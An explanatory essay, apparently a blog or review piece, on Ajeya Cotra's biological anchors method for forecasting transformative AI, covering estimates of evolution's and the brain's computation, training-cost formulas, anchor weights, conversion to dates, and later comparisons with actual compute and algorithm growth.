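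Shulman and Bostrom dispute this kind of pessimism. They doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that copies nature most closely. Engineers could build a world that rewards abstract reasoning, and AI programs already develop in very abstract settings, such as theorem proving. This is a good reason to expect that nobody will need 10^60 FLOP. But it also makes evolution a weaker precedent, because we only know that intelligence can evolve on Earth, not in an artificial world that takes little compute to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest environment that would be sufficient. They gave up partly because the answer would have depended on speculation about what evolution could have managed with, when the anchor was meant to be based on what evolution actually did.

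Jennifer Lin, in *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), adds that the simulated brains would need bodies with senses and limbs. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin doesn't expect this to be a technological obstacle, but it could take up a significant share of the computation.

Lin's other objection is harder to answer with more computing power. A simulated evolution needs a rule for which brain designs can arise, and nobody knows how to write one that is sure to include a brain like ours. Real brains have elaborate feedback loops, and their wiring changes over a lifetime. One reader who disagreed with the review wrote that researchers might define the space of designs too narrowly and leave out the right one, or so widely that even 10^44 FLOP would not find it. The reader thought that Lin put the probability of this problem at about 50 per cent and that Cotra put it at about 10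 per cent, and considered even 5 per cent generous. Lin accepted this description and agreed that the disagreement came down to different intuitions, so a better count of ancient neurons would not resolve it.

### An estimate from sunlight

Ege Erdil avoids counting animals altogether. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil starts from Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the Sun. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, that would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then makes several large deductions, which Ahuja and Schmidt itemise:

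- two orders of magnitude, because the Earth's surface is a hundred times hotter than that
- two or three, because one arithmetic operation takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four or five, because real systems use far more energy than the minimum
- two or three, because most sunlight does nothing for evolution.

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Erdil offers this estimate as a number large enough to be safe. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the 10^45 figure to Cotra, but Cotra's report gives 10^41.

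Ahuja and Schmidt keep the energy budget but replace the theoretical minimum with human efficiency. A joule that a person uses surely yields more computation than an average joule of sunlight, much of which is reflected back into space. Converting the Earth's energy into computation at the human rate should therefore give an overestimate, which can serve as an upper bound. Using the brain's energy consumption alone, they get an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP. Using all the food a person eats, they get 2 × 10^40, which they adopt as their revised upper bound. Their best guesses are much lower, at 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

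The revised bound is only a factor of five below Cotra's, which comes from a different method, but human efficiency alone doesn't produce that agreement. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would yield about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Reaching 6 × 10^40 takes a further cut of more than six orders of magnitude, presumably for sunlight that never powered a nervous system. A cut of that size is plausible because plants capture only about a thousandth of the energy, animals eat a small part of what plants capture, and nerves use a small part of what animals eat. But each of those fractions is a rough guess, so the method can at best check the order of magnitude.

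An energy budget does not resolve Sempere's objection either. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a natural process on a computer may take more energy than the process did.

### Do nematodes belong in the sum?

Humans are not descended from nematodes, but Cotra uses them as a stand-in for our ancestors. She guesses that our average ancestor over the whole period was tiny, did about as much computation as a nematode, and was one of about 10^21 alive at the time.

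A count based on nematodes describes our own line poorly. Our ancestors have been vertebrates for roughly the last 520 million years, with far more neurons than a nematode but far smaller populations. Nematodes are also a whole branch of animals, with a great many species evolving separately, while our ancestors at any one time belonged to a single species. The worms belong in the sum only because someone running a search from scratch couldn't know in advance which line would lead to intelligence, and would have to run them all.

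Another way to meet the complaint is to leave the worms out and see what happens. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* does this by counting generations of our more recent ancestors and charging each individual for a human-sized brain:

| What is counted | Generations | Individuals at a time | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent human history | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^31 to 10^35 |
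| The evolution of *Homo sapiens* | 100,000 | 1 million | 10^35 to 10^39 |
| The evolution of mammals | 1 million | 1 billion | 10^39 to 10^43 |

The estimate in the last row is rough. It is too high because most mammals had brains far smaller than ours, and too low because a million generations would have to last 200 years each to cover the history of mammals. Even so, a forecaster who counts mammals instead of worms still gets a total near 10^41.

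The smaller totals in the first two rows apply only if engineers already have a suitable starting point. To repeat only the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, they would need to start with something as capable as an ape's brain. Whether 10^35 FLOP is a reasonable bound therefore depends on whether they can reach that point with less computation than repeating the earlier evolution would take.

### Selection as a wasteful search

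Cotra treats the anchor of 10^41 FLOP as a soft upper bound. Researchers with that much computation would probably succeed, and they would probably need less.

One source of waste is population size. The number of worms in the soil depends on the available food and space, not on how many are needed for intelligence to evolve, and Cotra thinks it was probably far larger than necessary. Doubling a population of 10^21 doubles the computation but doesn't necessarily halve the time until a useful mutation appears.

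Each trial in natural selection also provides poor information. An animal with a slightly better brain may still drown or catch a disease before it breeds, so it takes many lives to show that the brain was better. Engineers can test the ability they want directly and repeat the test under the same conditions. Shulman and Bostrom add that dangerous surroundings weaken selection for learning, because an animal that will soon die has little time to use what it learns. An engineer whose search got stuck could also change the test or set a series of gradually harder tests.

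Engineers can also use gradients, which evolution could not. Adjusting GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one at a time, to see which way each should move, would take 175 billion trial runs. Gradient descent gets the same information with roughly the computation of three runs. This comparison somewhat overstates the engineers' advantage, because evolution did not have to set every synapse. It searched over genomes, and the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, from which a brain grows and then learns for itself. Even so, evolution gets much less information from one organism's life than engineers get from one gradient.

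Nobody has a good estimate of how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all we know. Reducing Cotra's anchor of 10^41 FLOP by 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10^16 FLOP, or ten seconds of activity in one human brain, so at least the largest saving can't apply to a total as low as Cotra's.

Cotra left the anchor unchanged despite these savings, partly for simplicity and partly because the count may be too low in other ways. It omits the forerunners of true neurons, and for the earliest animals, which had hardly any nerves, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Lowering the anchor would also have put it below another of Cotra's estimates, based on extrapolating from existing neural networks, even though the evolution anchor is supposed to describe a less efficient search.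 Cotra did allow for the savings in the distribution of possible values around 10^41, which has a long tail towards smaller amounts.

### AlphaStar and the first jellyfish

What machines have already learned to do gives some evidence of how much computation evolution wasted. AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the strategy game StarCraft II at the level of top human players. Its training used about 10^23 FLOP, more than any other training run of 2019. For this comparison, Cotra assumes that the ancestral population performed 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, a little less than in the main estimate. At that rate, evolution performed as much computation as AlphaStar's entire training in about three hundredths of a second, or one hundredth under the main estimate.

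If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. It was far more capable, at least at StarCraft. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is about as much computation as evolution used in two seconds.

One respondent to Erdil argued that results like this show that a theory based on evolution's total computation fails to predict the success of deep learning, and so deserves no further consideration. Erdil replied that the anchor is an upper bound and was never Cotra's central estimate. Erdil is right about the logic, because finding that a task needs little computation doesn't refute an upper bound on how much it could need. But the respondent has a point about usefulness, because the more machines can do with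 a few seconds' worth of evolution's computation, the less a forecaster learns from the total for 600 million years.

The comparison does not show how much more efficient engineers are at producing general intelligence. Evolution's total is 10^18 times AlphaStar's, but AlphaStar mastered only one game, which no animal evolved to play, and it began by imitating recorded games between humans. Its training total also excludes the research that went into its design. Cotra's better examples are recognising objects and controlling movement. Natural selection strongly favoured both abilities, and machines made substantial progress on them with vastly less computation than it took to evolve them. Other parts of intelligence may still need more computation to reproduce, particularly if one of them depended on the kind of luck that Erdil's correction allows for.

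Cotra put the chance that transformative AI would need more computation than evolution used, given the algorithms of 2020, at about 10 per cent, and could see a case for 25 per cent but not for 50. Evolution's estimated computation was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could afford at the time, and few of the experts who were sceptical of machine learning had ever considered a training run that large.

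GPT-4 is a more awkward comparison than AlphaStar because it writes fluent prose, an ability that appeared only at the very end of the 600 million years of evolution. But GPT-4 learned from human writing, so its training data already contained part of what evolution's computation had produced. The evolution anchor estimates the computation used by a search that began with a few dozen nerve cells, a starting point no language model developer has had to use.

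## Estimating what a brain computes and what it costs to train one

Instead of estimating the computation done over all of evolution, a forecaster can start from the human brain. It already has the abilities in question, and it learns most of its skills within a few decades. If we knew how much computation a brain does each second, and how much experience a similar machine would need, we could estimate the computation needed to train that machine. Five of Cotra's six biological anchors start from the human brain or genome.

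### Counting spikes

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task as well as a brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. Cotra took her figure for the brain from this work.

The main method starts from how neurons signal. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre to its synapses. There it can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of that effect in a single number, the synaptic weight, which resembles a parameter in an artificial network. So the simplest model of a brain does a little arithmetic each time a spike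 reaches a synapse:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Synapses in a human brain | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | about 0.1 to 2 |
| FLOP to model the effect of one spike | 1 to 100 |
| Total, rounded | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |

One FLOP per spike covers little more than applying the synapse's weight, while a hundred also allows for more complicated synaptic behavior. Neurons also communicate through chemicals that drift between cells, through direct electrical junctions and perhaps through the electric fields around them. Other brain cells, called glia, send signals too. Carlsmith argues that including these processes would not raise the total much, partly because many of them are far slower than spikes.

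10^15 FLOP/s is the middle of that range. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. Both estimates are of how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does. The most efficient way to do it might not resemble a brain, and could take much less.

### Checking the count

Another method starts with the computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec did this in 1998 with the retina and got about 10^14 instructions per second. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and because nobody knows everything that the visual cortex does, so a program that recognises images may be doing only part of its job. Still, estimates from the visual cortex provide weak evidence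 that the range from counting spikes is not much too low.

Landauer's principle, which Erdil applied to sunlight, limits how much a brain can compute. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If one arithmetic operation takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed, the limit is between 7 × 10^18 and 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A warmer brain would have a lower limit, because each erasure would take more energy. A forum post, *Structural estimates of human computation*, arrives at 1.7 × 10^24 logical operations and mistakenly suggests that its number exceeds earlier ones because the brain is warmer than people had thought.

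Carlsmith also mentions estimating the brain's computation from how much information its parts exchange, but did not vet those estimates.

Forecasters who have repeated the estimate since then have mostly stayed close to 10^15. One spent several months on it using different sources and favors a slightly higher figure, though below 5 × 10^15. Another multiplies 10^14 synapses by one spike a second and gets 10^14. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone who counts spikes assumes that little else matters to the brain's computation.

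Many neuroscientists would not accept that assumption. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple units that add up their inputs and either fire or don't, and artificial networks are descended from this description. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). His objection has experimental support. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London reported that reproducing the responses of one detailed model of a cortical neuron required an artificial network five to eight layers deep. If each layer has 256 units and the network runs a thousand times a second, it uses around 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, or nearly 10^20 FLOP/s for a brain.

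A figure that high would be right only if the brain's abilities depended on everything a neuron does. Some of those details may not matter, but nobody can yet show which ones. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and they still cannot simulate a worm that behaves like a real one across many situations. Carlsmith also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, a chip whose every part they could observe and control. The methods revealed patterns in the data but not how the chip processed information.

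Carlsmith noticed that experts tended to disagree about the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed. Others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Carlsmith also thought the people willing to be interviewed probably leaned towards lower estimates.

FLOP/s is also an incomplete measure because it leaves out memory capacity and speed. A simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) argues that a major obstacle for AI is the gap between artificial and natural intelligence in operating speed and memory management. A machine with 10^15 FLOP/s but too little or too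 slow memory would leave most of its arithmetic units idle.

Even so, hardware was no longer the obvious obstacle by 2020. A V100 chip cost about $10,000 and ran at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them matched the estimate for a brain. The program was still missing, so a forecaster also has to estimate the cost of training one.

### The cost of growing up

The simplest estimate of the computation needed to train a brain treats childhood as the training run. Cotra assumes that an intelligent person reaches peak productivity about a billion seconds, or 32 years, after birth. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds performs 10^24 FLOP. This estimate, called the lifetime anchor, is only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar.

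Cotra doubted that the lifetime anchor was the right one, but worked out its most plausible version. She raised its median by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP, and called the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary. Part of her reason was that GPT-3 and AlphaStar had trained on many lifetimes of experience and still could not do most of what an adult can. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion word-fragments, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or roughly a hundred lifetimes of 32 years. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft.

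She also expected any inefficiency in a machine's design to raise training computation in two ways. A machine that needs ten times the brain's computation to run will probably also have about ten times as many parameters, and larger networks need more training data. The total computation needed for training then rises almost a hundredfold.

Comparisons from other fields of technology supported the same conclusion. Paul Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to operate but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought that training a brain was more like manufacturing than operation.

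Her other reason was that evolution may give a baby, at birth, a rough sense of what faces look like, how languages are structured, where one object ends and another begins, and how things move. A network that starts from random parameters has none of this. Its designers would have to find out by trial and error how to build it in, or the network would need extra computation to learn it.

A modest correction to the lifetime anchor understates the problem of inborn knowledge. The 10^24 FLOP covers only computation after birth, in a brain that evolution has already prepared for learning. If that preparation consists of a few hints about faces and edges, engineers can replace it with little compute. But if it includes the method of learning, the anchor leaves out the most compute-intensive part, and the compute required could be anywhere between that of one lifetime and that of all of evolution.

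The anchor also assumes that one lifetime is the right amount of training to count. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* points out that almost anyone can learn to classify photographs, so one childhood is a fair comparison for that task. But for rarer abilities, you can't expect to succeed by training just one brain. An estimate of the training needed to produce a great mathematician has to include the many people who studied mathematics and did not become one.

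Cotra then adjusted the distribution to reflect that nobody had yet built transformative AI. Companies could easily have afforded training runs as large as AlphaStar's, or many times larger, so if 10^24 FLOP were enough, somebody would probably have trained it. She gave no probability to values below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10^28. Her adjustment assumes that companies would have known what to build. GPT-4's training, about three years after AlphaStar's, used about twenty times as much compute as the original anchor.

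### A formula for training

Cotra put more weight on three neural-network anchors, which use the brain only to estimate how large a machine would have to be. She then used the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how much training a machine of that size would need. In words, the cost of training is the cost of running the model for one second, times the number of seconds in each piece of experience, times the number of pieces. In symbols:

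training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the running cost, in FLOP per "subjective second". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second, such as three or four words of text.
- H is the horizon length, which measures how much experience the learner needs before it can tell whether a change made it better or worse. It is also in subjective seconds.
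- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants estimated from experiments on how much data networks of different sizes need. K × P^α is the number of data points, each one horizon long.

Cotra's central value for α is 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters takes about six times as many data points to train. Running it also usually takes ten times as much computation, so training it takes about sixty times as much.

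For F, Cotra took 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. To get from F to P, she assumed that a network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and that it processes between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. These input rates fit how often synapses receive spikes, how fast people talk and read, and how quickly they react. Together, the two ranges allow 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, and she settled on about 3 × 10^14, roughly the number of synapses in a brain.

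The medium-horizon anchor assumes horizons between 17 minutes and 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours, or about 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. With about 10^14 data points, the sum is:

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

This is Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor. Multiplying her central values for the constants would give somewhat more, about 6 × 10^14 data points and 2 × 10^35 FLOP. The published median comes from combining whole probability distributions, which can give a different answer.

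| Neural-network anchor | Range of horizon lengths | Median horizon | Median training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP |

All three anchors use the same estimate of the brain's computation. The top and bottom rows differ by seven orders of magnitude almost entirely because of the horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty.

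### How long a learner waits for feedback

A network that predicts the next word can be scored after each word, so its horizon is about one word. If a network has to run a company, it may take years to tell whether it is doing well, so its horizon is much longer. Cotra thought short horizons would be enough for a good deal of useful work, including customer service, routine programming and finding citations, but she was unsure whether they would be enough for transformative AI.

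The doubt comes from evolution. Transformative AI would probably have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do, and standard training methods had not come close despite decades of use. Cotra guessed that engineers would have to train a network to learn this efficiently, a process called meta-learning, rather than design such a learner by hand.

Natural selection probably gave humans the ability to learn quickly, and Cotra guesses that this took hundreds of millions of generations. The effect of a genetic change showed up only after an animal had lived and bred, which probably took months or years on average. If engineers need the same sort of feedback, each of their data points will also take months or years.

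But engineers, unlike natural selection, can give feedback before the final outcome. Parents praise a child for doing homework long before it brings any benefit, and human raters can reward a machine's early progress in the same way. A network can also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, or imitate people who already know how to do a long task. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty. Its fast tactical play was good enough to make up for mediocre strategy.

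In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explains why he doubts that transformative AI will come from trial and error on long tasks at all.

A realistic training run would mix short lessons with long ones. Cotra tried a simple model in which a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest lessons, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so the choice between these values of q, which nothing in biology determines, changes the estimate by a factor of about 150,000.

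Experiments have since tested part of Cotra's formula. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, which describes research from 2023, reports that the computation needed to train networks by trial and error also follows a power law in their size, with an exponent similar to the one for other kinds of training. The multiplier varied greatly between environments. This supports the shape of Cotra's equation, but a forecaster still cannot work out the multiplier for a new task solely from how long its feedback takes.

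### A brain from 750 megabytes

Cotra's genome anchor uses the size of the human genome, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, for P and leaves the running cost at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Because natural selection searched over genomes one generation at a time, the anchor assumes horizons of 1 to 32 years, averaging about five. The median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which corresponds to about 2 × 10^9 data points:

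10^16 × 1.6 × 10^8 × 2 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^33 FLOP

Total training compute stays manageable under this anchor, even though each training sample is long, because so few samples are needed. The medium-horizon anchor uses samples thousands of times shorter but requires ten times as much compute.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the small size of the genome a "genomic bottleneck". *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and identifying the neuron at the other end of each takes about 8 bits, so its whole wiring diagram would fit in 8 kilobytes. Its genome holds about 25 megabytes, far more than it would need. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, so identifying one takes about 36 bits, and listing the connections for 10^14 synapses would take some 450 terabytes, 600,000 times what the human genome holds. The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, with much of the detail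 left to chance and experience.

Sergey Shuvaev, Divyansha Lachi, Alexei Koulakov and Zador tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding Innate Ability through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024). In place of a genome, they used a small network that takes the labels of two units in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the small network so that the large one would work well before it had any experience. This method compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and their performance "at birth" sometimes approached that of fully trained networks. On more complex problems, the compressed networks also adapted better to new tasks.

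A compact description can therefore produce a capable network, and compressing a network through a bottleneck may even help it learn. But these results come from tasks that ordinary training already handled, while Cotra's anchor requires compressing a machine that nobody has built by a factor of about 400,000.

Cotra was sceptical that researchers could design a model as compact as a genome. Existing networks did at most about a hundred operations with each parameter at a time, whereas a genome-like design would do millions. This would save so much computation that people would already be doing it if it were easy. It was also unclear whether gradient descent could search such a compressed space.

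She found it more plausible that a machine might have as many parameters as an ordinary network and learn most of what it knows from short lessons, while the size of the genome limits how much it has to learn from long ones. She tested this against mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. She supposed that learning an unfamiliar video game in about an hour takes a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Training an ordinary network of that size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters, would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that would cost $200 million, so unsurprisingly nobody had done it.

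If the cost depended on the size of the mouse genome, one hour-long lesson per byte would be enough:

3,600 × 10^11 × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

This would have cost two or three million dollars. Researchers had tried and failed to train networks to pick up complex skills quickly, which Cotra took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

The test is less decisive than she suggests, because its strength as evidence depends on whether anyone had spent a few million dollars on this problem with a suitable method. A failure in 2020 could mean that the genome anchor is wrong, or just that nobody had found the right set of games and lessons.

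### Kidneys, solar panels and bees

Most of these anchors depend on how a machine's efficiency compares with a brain's. Cotra put the compute needed to run the machine, F, at ten times the brain's. Because the number of parameters rises with F, an error of one order of magnitude in F changes the neural-network anchors by nearly two orders of magnitude.

David Schneider-Joseph questioned the basis for this factor in a comment on *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026) on the same blog. Cotra had drawn on comparisons between nature and technology. Dialysis machines are much less efficient than kidneys, for example, while solar panels are more efficient than leaves. She had also considered a V100's FLOP per watt. Schneider-Joseph notes that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine-learning algorithms in 2020 and would have given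 much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

This is a serious problem for a forecast that gives dates. Cotra's formula is supposed to estimate the compute needed for training with 2020 algorithms, and she then lowered that estimate for later years as algorithms improved. If the starting point depends on comparisons involving kidneys and leaves, there is no particular reason to date it to 2020. Some of the formula does come from the networks of that time, including the constants for how much data they need. A better estimate of the efficiency factor would compare machines with animals on the same task.

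Eleni Shor (2021), posting on LessWrong as guicost, attempted this as an intern at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had claimed that computer-vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Shor looked for a task that researchers had given to both bees and models. The choice of task matters a great deal. On arithmetic, for example, a person uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer, but we can't infer anything about general intelligence from that ratio.

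Shor chose the task of sorting images into categories after seeing very few examples. In a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, bees flew into a maze and saw a sample picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. They then had to pick the picture that matched the sample's category from four new ones, one from each category. They chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Shor estimated, after various approximations, that a machine-learning model from 2019 could match the bees with about 1,000 times less computation.

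Applying that ratio directly to people would put the computation needed to run transformative AI at 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, compared with Cotra's 10^16. Shor did not recommend lowering the estimate that far. The bees needed far fewer practice tasks than the model did, though they may have started with useful knowledge from evolution. Shor concluded that the evidence broadly supported using animals as a guide, and that it suggested transformative AI would need somewhat less computation to run than the brain does.

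The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the comparison favoured the machine because the model did only one task, while a bee uses the same eyes and brain to judge distance, detect movement and find its way home. A bee can probably also handle more varied images. It may sometimes know the right answer but fly elsewhere because it wants something else, so its 60 per cent could understate what it understands. Another commenter added that probably only a small part of a bee's visual system does this task, so counting all of it exaggerates the computation the bee uses.

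Shah guessed that these biases amounted to a factor of about 50, which would leave transformative AI needing 20 times less computation than a human brain, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP per subjective second. This is 200 times less than Cotra assumed. If the number of parameters fell in proportion, training would take about 14,000 times less computation. The medium-horizon anchor would drop from 3 × 10^34 to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, below Cotra's median for short horizons. Shah called the factor a wild guess, and it rests on a single task and species. But unlike the comparisons involving kidneys and solar panels, it compares a brain with the algorithms of the time.

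## Turning the estimates into dates and scoring them

Estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP across the anchors. Cotra turned that range into a date by judging how likely each anchor was to be right and forecasting when somebody could afford the training. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she explains that she uses the year training becomes affordable as a stand-in for the year transformative AI arrives. The year of affordability is concrete enough to have a median, though she allows that transformative AI could arrive earlier or later.

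### Weighing the anchors

Cotra gave each anchor a probability of describing the smallest amount of computation that would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | Median cost in FLOP | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
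| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | higher still | 10% | 100% |

Cotra started with the largest requirements. She put 10 per cent on training needing more compute than evolution's total, then estimated an 80 per cent chance that the amount in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. She regarded that anchor as a "naive" default, because it assumes a network of the usual kind, somewhat larger than a brain, and no shortcut for learning skills that take months to show results. Training could still need more compute if gradient descent kept getting stuck in poor solutions, or if brains do much more computation than Carlsmith estimated. Cotra saw no strong reason to expect either, though she could understand someone who lowered the 80 per cent to a third.

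The medium-horizon anchor got the most weight because human feedback, or splitting long tasks into short ones, might bring horizons of months down to hours or days. Getting them down to seconds seemed harder. But several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training computation, so the short-horizon anchor got 20 per cent. The lifetime anchor got only 5 per cent, partly because machines consistently need many more examples than people to learn a similar skill.

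Cotra had reduced the probability that the lifetime anchor gave to levels of computation companies could already afford. Before combining the anchors, she applied the same correction to all of them. It removed about 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's probability and less than 5 per cent from each of the anchors requiring more computation, so it hardly affected the middle of the forecast.

The running total reaches 50 per cent about halfway through the medium-horizon anchor, which puts the combined median near 3 × 10^34 FLOP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) objects that the distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, so it should do little to reduce anyone's uncertainty about dates. Cotra had described her numbers as "very much in flux" when she released them in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020).

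### From operations to years

The computation in the largest training run grows when companies spend more and when chips get cheaper. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Forecasters usually account for this by multiplying the physical computation by the gain from better algorithms, and they call the product effective compute.

Suppose the largest run today uses C FLOP, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. A requirement of R FLOP, measured with today's algorithms, then comes within reach after:

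years = log(R ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

For 2020, C can be the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. If R is 3 × 10^34, the gap is 11 orders of magnitude. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the growth that Cotra expected as 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, which would close the gap in about 20 years, in 2040. The same article gives a rate of 10.7-fold a year from later data, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, which would close it in about 11 years, in 2031.

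Cotra's median date for transformative AI in *Biological Anchors* was 2052, later than the worked example's 2040. Her model gave a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The worked example gives an earlier date mainly because it keeps growth constant, and spending cannot keep multiplying for decades. Cotra later explained that by the 2040s or 2050s companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing that quickly. Further progress towards the requirement would then have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms alone. She also assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century if the requirement was higher than the evolution anchor, which is one reason the probability for 2100 is no higher.

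### Cotra's own revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Her new estimates were a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050.

Her most important reason, which did not involve brains or evolution, was that she now thought a transformative system would need fewer abilities. In 2020 she had imagined that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help to build others that could do the rest. For example, if researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist and AI systems made their work ten times faster, they would need only one more year.

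This also weakened the case for long horizons, which rested on the need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. A system that only had to speed up AI research could do without that ability, at least at first. But companies had found fewer profitable uses for language models than she had expected, which she took as a reason to expect later dates.

She has since found that even her short-range forecasts were too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a prediction about the "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. It is measured by METR, the AI testing organisation where she now works. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR already estimated about 12 hours for a new model,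 Claude Opus 4.6, though the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

### Where the forecast went wrong

Nobody can score a median of 2052 in 2026, but we can check the growth rates behind it. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten does so in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relying on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox used figures from the research group Epoch AI, based on data since 2020 and on companies' plans. He examined Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. Davidson kept similar growth rates but allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

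| Yearly multiple | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Better algorithms | about 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 is the growth in physical computation that Cotra's other two numbers imply. She and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the trend towards longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithms. If Cotra had got only the algorithms right, effective compute would have grown about 8.3-fold a year, and the 11 orders of magnitude in the worked example would have taken 12 years instead of 20. If she had got only the physical computation right, they would have taken about 16 years.

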